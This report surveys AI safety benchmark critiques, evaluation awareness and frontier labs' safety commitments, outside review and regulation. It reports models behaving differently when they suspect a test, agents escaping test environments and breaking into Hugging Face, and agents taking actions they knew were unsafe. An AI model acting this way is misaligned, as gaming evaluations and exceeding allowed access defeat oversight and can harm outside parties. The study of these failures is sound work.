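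Across chat models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term, had a correlation of only 20.1%, so Ren and colleagues recommend it instead. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, however, its correlation reached 47.9%, above their own threshold. The Brier score still works for comparing calibration methods on a single model, as long as the model's accuracy stays about the same, but it is unreliable for ranking different models.

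### Explanations and remedies

Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing. The first is association, as people tend to label whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety work. Second, companies report safety metrics that correlate with general ability for public relations, particularly under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, a motive close to the one behind ethics washing. Third, researchers describe general progress as safety to win grants. All three are plausible, but the study measured none of them. A high correlation shows that a benchmark could mislead people, but not that anyone used it for that purpose.

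Their recommendations follow more directly from the data. New safety benchmarks should report how closely their scores correlate with general capabilities, and designers should look for safety properties that do not simply rise with ability. Developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made progress beyond what comes with greater general ability, and they should recheck the benchmarks as training methods change.

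### Where the inference is weak

A property can improve with general ability and still matter for safety. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is less dangerous to patients, whether its developer worked on truthfulness or just trained it on more data. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist or worsen as models grow, because the others will probably shrink anyway. They add that a more truthful model may also know more about weapons, so progress on one property does not mean that overall risk has fallen. Their argument is about where effort should go and who deserves credit for an improvement, not whether the improvement is real.

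A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as they also point out, since random scores would correlate with nothing. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which the less correlated of two measures is the worse one. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and judges whether each record is unsafe. The share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless barely correlated with MMLU across 20 models (+0.16), but a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on harmless and unsafe records, would give that model only 0.5, and its correlation with MMLU was +0.71.

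Large negative correlations also need careful interpretation. Ren and colleagues count WMDP among the benchmarks that are not prone to safetywashing, since general progress makes its scores worse. But the biosecurity test has a −87.5% correlation with capabilities, so it almost measures capabilities in reverse, and a developer could do well on it by releasing a weak model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, explain why this scoring might still be right. Safety benchmarks measure a model's potential to cause harm, and GPT-5 may deserve a worse score than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. Removing the correlation from such a test would hide the danger that comes with greater capability.

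Correlations across models are also weak evidence about a technique that researchers test on a single model, before and after applying it, because the model's general ability may not have changed. Ren and colleagues considered relying on a norm of holding the model constant, but thought it too weak. Researchers studying how image classifiers handle corrupted images had proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a company's old and new models, but not a well-controlled experiment.

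The study's broadest conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research, has the least support. Alignment theory reasons from large future risks to present research problems, and Ren and colleagues had found that verbal arguments poorly predict which benchmarks correlate with general ability. People give similar reasons for studying deliberately altered text and jailbreaks, yet one benchmark of altered text had a 65.5% correlation with ability, while the jailbreak tests correlated negatively. However, correlations between existing benchmarks cannot rule out the rare failures that worry many alignment theorists, because, as the researchers acknowledge, current benchmarks may not capture them.

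### Studies of newer models

All 26 chat models dated from 2024 or earlier and were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models, some of them closed, which nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025. They measured general ability with MMLU and GPQA, one of which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark. They later added more models for two of the three outcomes below.

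| Outcome | Correlation with ability, 20–21 models | Correlation with ability, 40–41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing simulated retail tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

General ability predicted fairly well whether an agent would do its job, but it predicted safe behavior poorly and inconsistently. Wang and colleagues' larger sample suggests that resistance to jailbreaks may now rise with ability, whereas Ren and colleagues had found the opposite. But the two studies used different models and prompts, and the change between Wang and colleagues' samples could be due to chance.

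Wang and colleagues also compared models of similar ability from different developers. After they adjusted for ability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in safety ranks on blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on jailbreaks. Only seven developers had enough models for this comparison, and it cannot show what caused the differences. Still, the result would be expected if developers' choices affect safety, and it counts against the idea that safety scores measure only general ability.

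The same study showed that correlations from small samples, including some of these, can be unreliable. Two of its benchmarks appeared negatively related across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but showed no relation across 18, at +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They found preliminary evidence in several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In other benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, which fits the earlier contrast between moral knowledge and behaviour.

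Other researchers who audit AI evaluations have taken up the approach. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, describes Ren and colleagues' study as the closest to its own method. No one appears to have counted how many developers have followed the advice to report capabilities correlations.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-designed benchmark is weak evidence if models behave differently in tests than in use, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for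 three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum user cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the score in opposite directions.

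## Safety promises at frontier AI companies, 2023–2026

A safety test constrains a company only if a bad result obliges it to act. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have published safety frameworks, in which they state what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The company tests new models against the capability thresholds in its framework, such as the ability to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. If a model crosses a threshold, or the company cannot show that the model is below the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards before release and sometimes before further training. The company usually chooses the tests and judges the results itself, and its leaders can rewrite the framework. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy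 (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

Four questions help distinguish a promise that constrains a company from one that mainly improves its image. They are a rough test for the cases below, not a standard researchers have agreed on.

1. Was the decision costly? Lost revenue, time or advantage over rivals is hard to fake.
2. Did a rule written beforehand require it? If not, the company may have acted only because the moment suited it.
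3. Could the company drop the rule alone? If so, the rule may disappear when it becomes expensive.
4. Can outsiders check? If not, the public has only the company's word on the other three.

The last question repeats Wagner's demand for independent external oversight.

### OpenAI's pause in training

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

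- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models intended for release. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to that incident, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

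Some work stopped for longer. On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had, for example, built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI still judged the safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

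Critics noted that the caution came late. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, although OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's account supports some of the criticism. The company acknowledges that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools, and it extended its monitoring only afterwards.

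OpenAI reports that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It does not give a sum of money or say how much the pause delayed Astra's release, so outsiders cannot measure either. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, possibly the first such commitment by a frontier lab over cyber risk. This rule, written beforehand, partly explains the decision to slow down, but it explains the two-week pause less well because OpenAI was also reacting to an accident.

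OpenAI could have changed the rule, since the April 2025 version of the framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI told the White House about the delay and promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. Outside testers can confirm what a model can do, but the account of which training runs stopped, and for how long, comes from OpenAI.

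### Anthropic drops a unilateral commitment

Anthropic had promised more than OpenAI, but on 24 February 2026 it withdrew part of the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic says there that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
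|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | To carry out the company's own plans and report publicly on risk |
| Role of competitors | Anthropic would reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever others did | Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it does not |
| Safeguards for future models | Sets of required controls, largely undefined for the highest levels | A strong argument that the risk is contained, recommended for all developers |

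The new commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model and a rival is about to have one with weak safeguards, which is when a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic also complained of slow government action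 and a political climate hostile to regulation. It doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, and quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest standard of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible".

The argument about competitors is coherent, but Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation described in the argument had not yet arisen. The company therefore gave up the commitment before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, and nobody can know what it would have chosen. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might revise its commitments if competitors made none, so the promise was never as firm as many people took it to be.

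Anthropic announced the retreat openly, which counts in its favour. It says it could have defined the higher safeguard levels to be easy to meet, but decided against it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, judges honesty about constraints to be better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

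The old policy had at least one success inside Anthropic. In May 2025 the company activated the safeguards that the policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, including software that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it would not have developed these safeguards as far without the policy. It also says their cost was reasonable, so this case shows that the rule worked when compliance was affordable.

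Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and no veto over changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Frequent revisions may reflect better knowledge, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any particular wording.

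### What METR could see and publish

In place of the lost commitment, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Its main reviewer has been METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. The early terms were restrictive. Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's evaluation of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, published on 1 September (METR, 2026). It could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

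On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

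When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first promised embedded evaluators in September, the blogger SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not meaningfully check the company. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

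Two METR reports of 5 November offer some evidence on both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work began in August, before the evaluators moved in, and drew on internal data and about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about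 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which makes Gyges's doubts about its independence more important.

The second report shows why access still matters. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section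 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This was METR's second complaint of the kind. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. The August wording left out uncertainty that bore directly on a threshold, although it was not false, and only someone with the private version could have noticed the omission. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under version 3.0, reaching such a threshold would not by itself oblige the company to slow down.

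Outside review also depends on employees who will talk to the reviewers. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told the Associated Press that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a real interest in confidentiality and still frighten other staff by enforcing it. The three say they fear the dismissals have had this effect.

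### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Later that month the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine reasons he doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety. The company's response to the leak of a bill it had drafted for Congress had prompted the list. Amodei answered at length. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz set out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
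|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on faster AI research | Ordinary business that predates the industry's call to slow down |
| The loss of the RSP's unilateral commitment; a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Changes needed for flexibility |
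| A letter to Congress blaming Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration, later walked back; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override parts of state law | These could have been handled better |

Amodei therefore conceded three of the nine items, at least in how the company had handled them. He replied with his own list of choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, including supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying the Mythos model, clashing with the US Department of War, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepted that these choices had been expensive, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

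The two lists are partly about different questions. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some of its principles, but most of the items were choices its leaders made at the time, and later leaders could choose differently. The biological safeguards are stronger evidence because an earlier policy had required them. Calvin's first four items show a company racing to build more capable AI, which breaks no promise in its current policy. The letter to Congress comes closest to safetywashing because it gave legislators a more reassuring account of dangerous behaviour than Anthropic was later willing to defend.

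In November, Amodei (2026) proposed turning some of these choices into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Legislation would answer the third question in a way that no company policy can, because Anthropic could no longer drop the rules on its own. Much would depend on the text, however. Calvin complained that the earlier draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system.

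### Scoring the White House commitments

Individual cases can have the same selection problem as the refusals that company ethics teams announced. A promise that many companies have made can be checked more systematically. Starting in July 2023, a group that grew to 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing before release, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights.

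*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

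A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing. Some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can check the promises than of whether companies kept them, and OpenAI's high score does not indicate how well it contained its agents a year later.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

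California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They may change the framework, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

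SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin called weaker, and describes the RSP as voluntary. A company that breaks an ambitious policy outside its legal framework may therefore face no penalty, unless it has misled the public about it. For judging what a company is willing to have a court enforce, the compliance documents are a better guide than the better-known policies.

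General safety claims can also lead to lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The allegations are unproven and concern a consumer product rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. But if the cases reach the stage where each side must disclose evidence, the states could obtain internal records of what OpenAI knew when it made its claims. Voluntary reviewers cannot compel a company to hand over such records.
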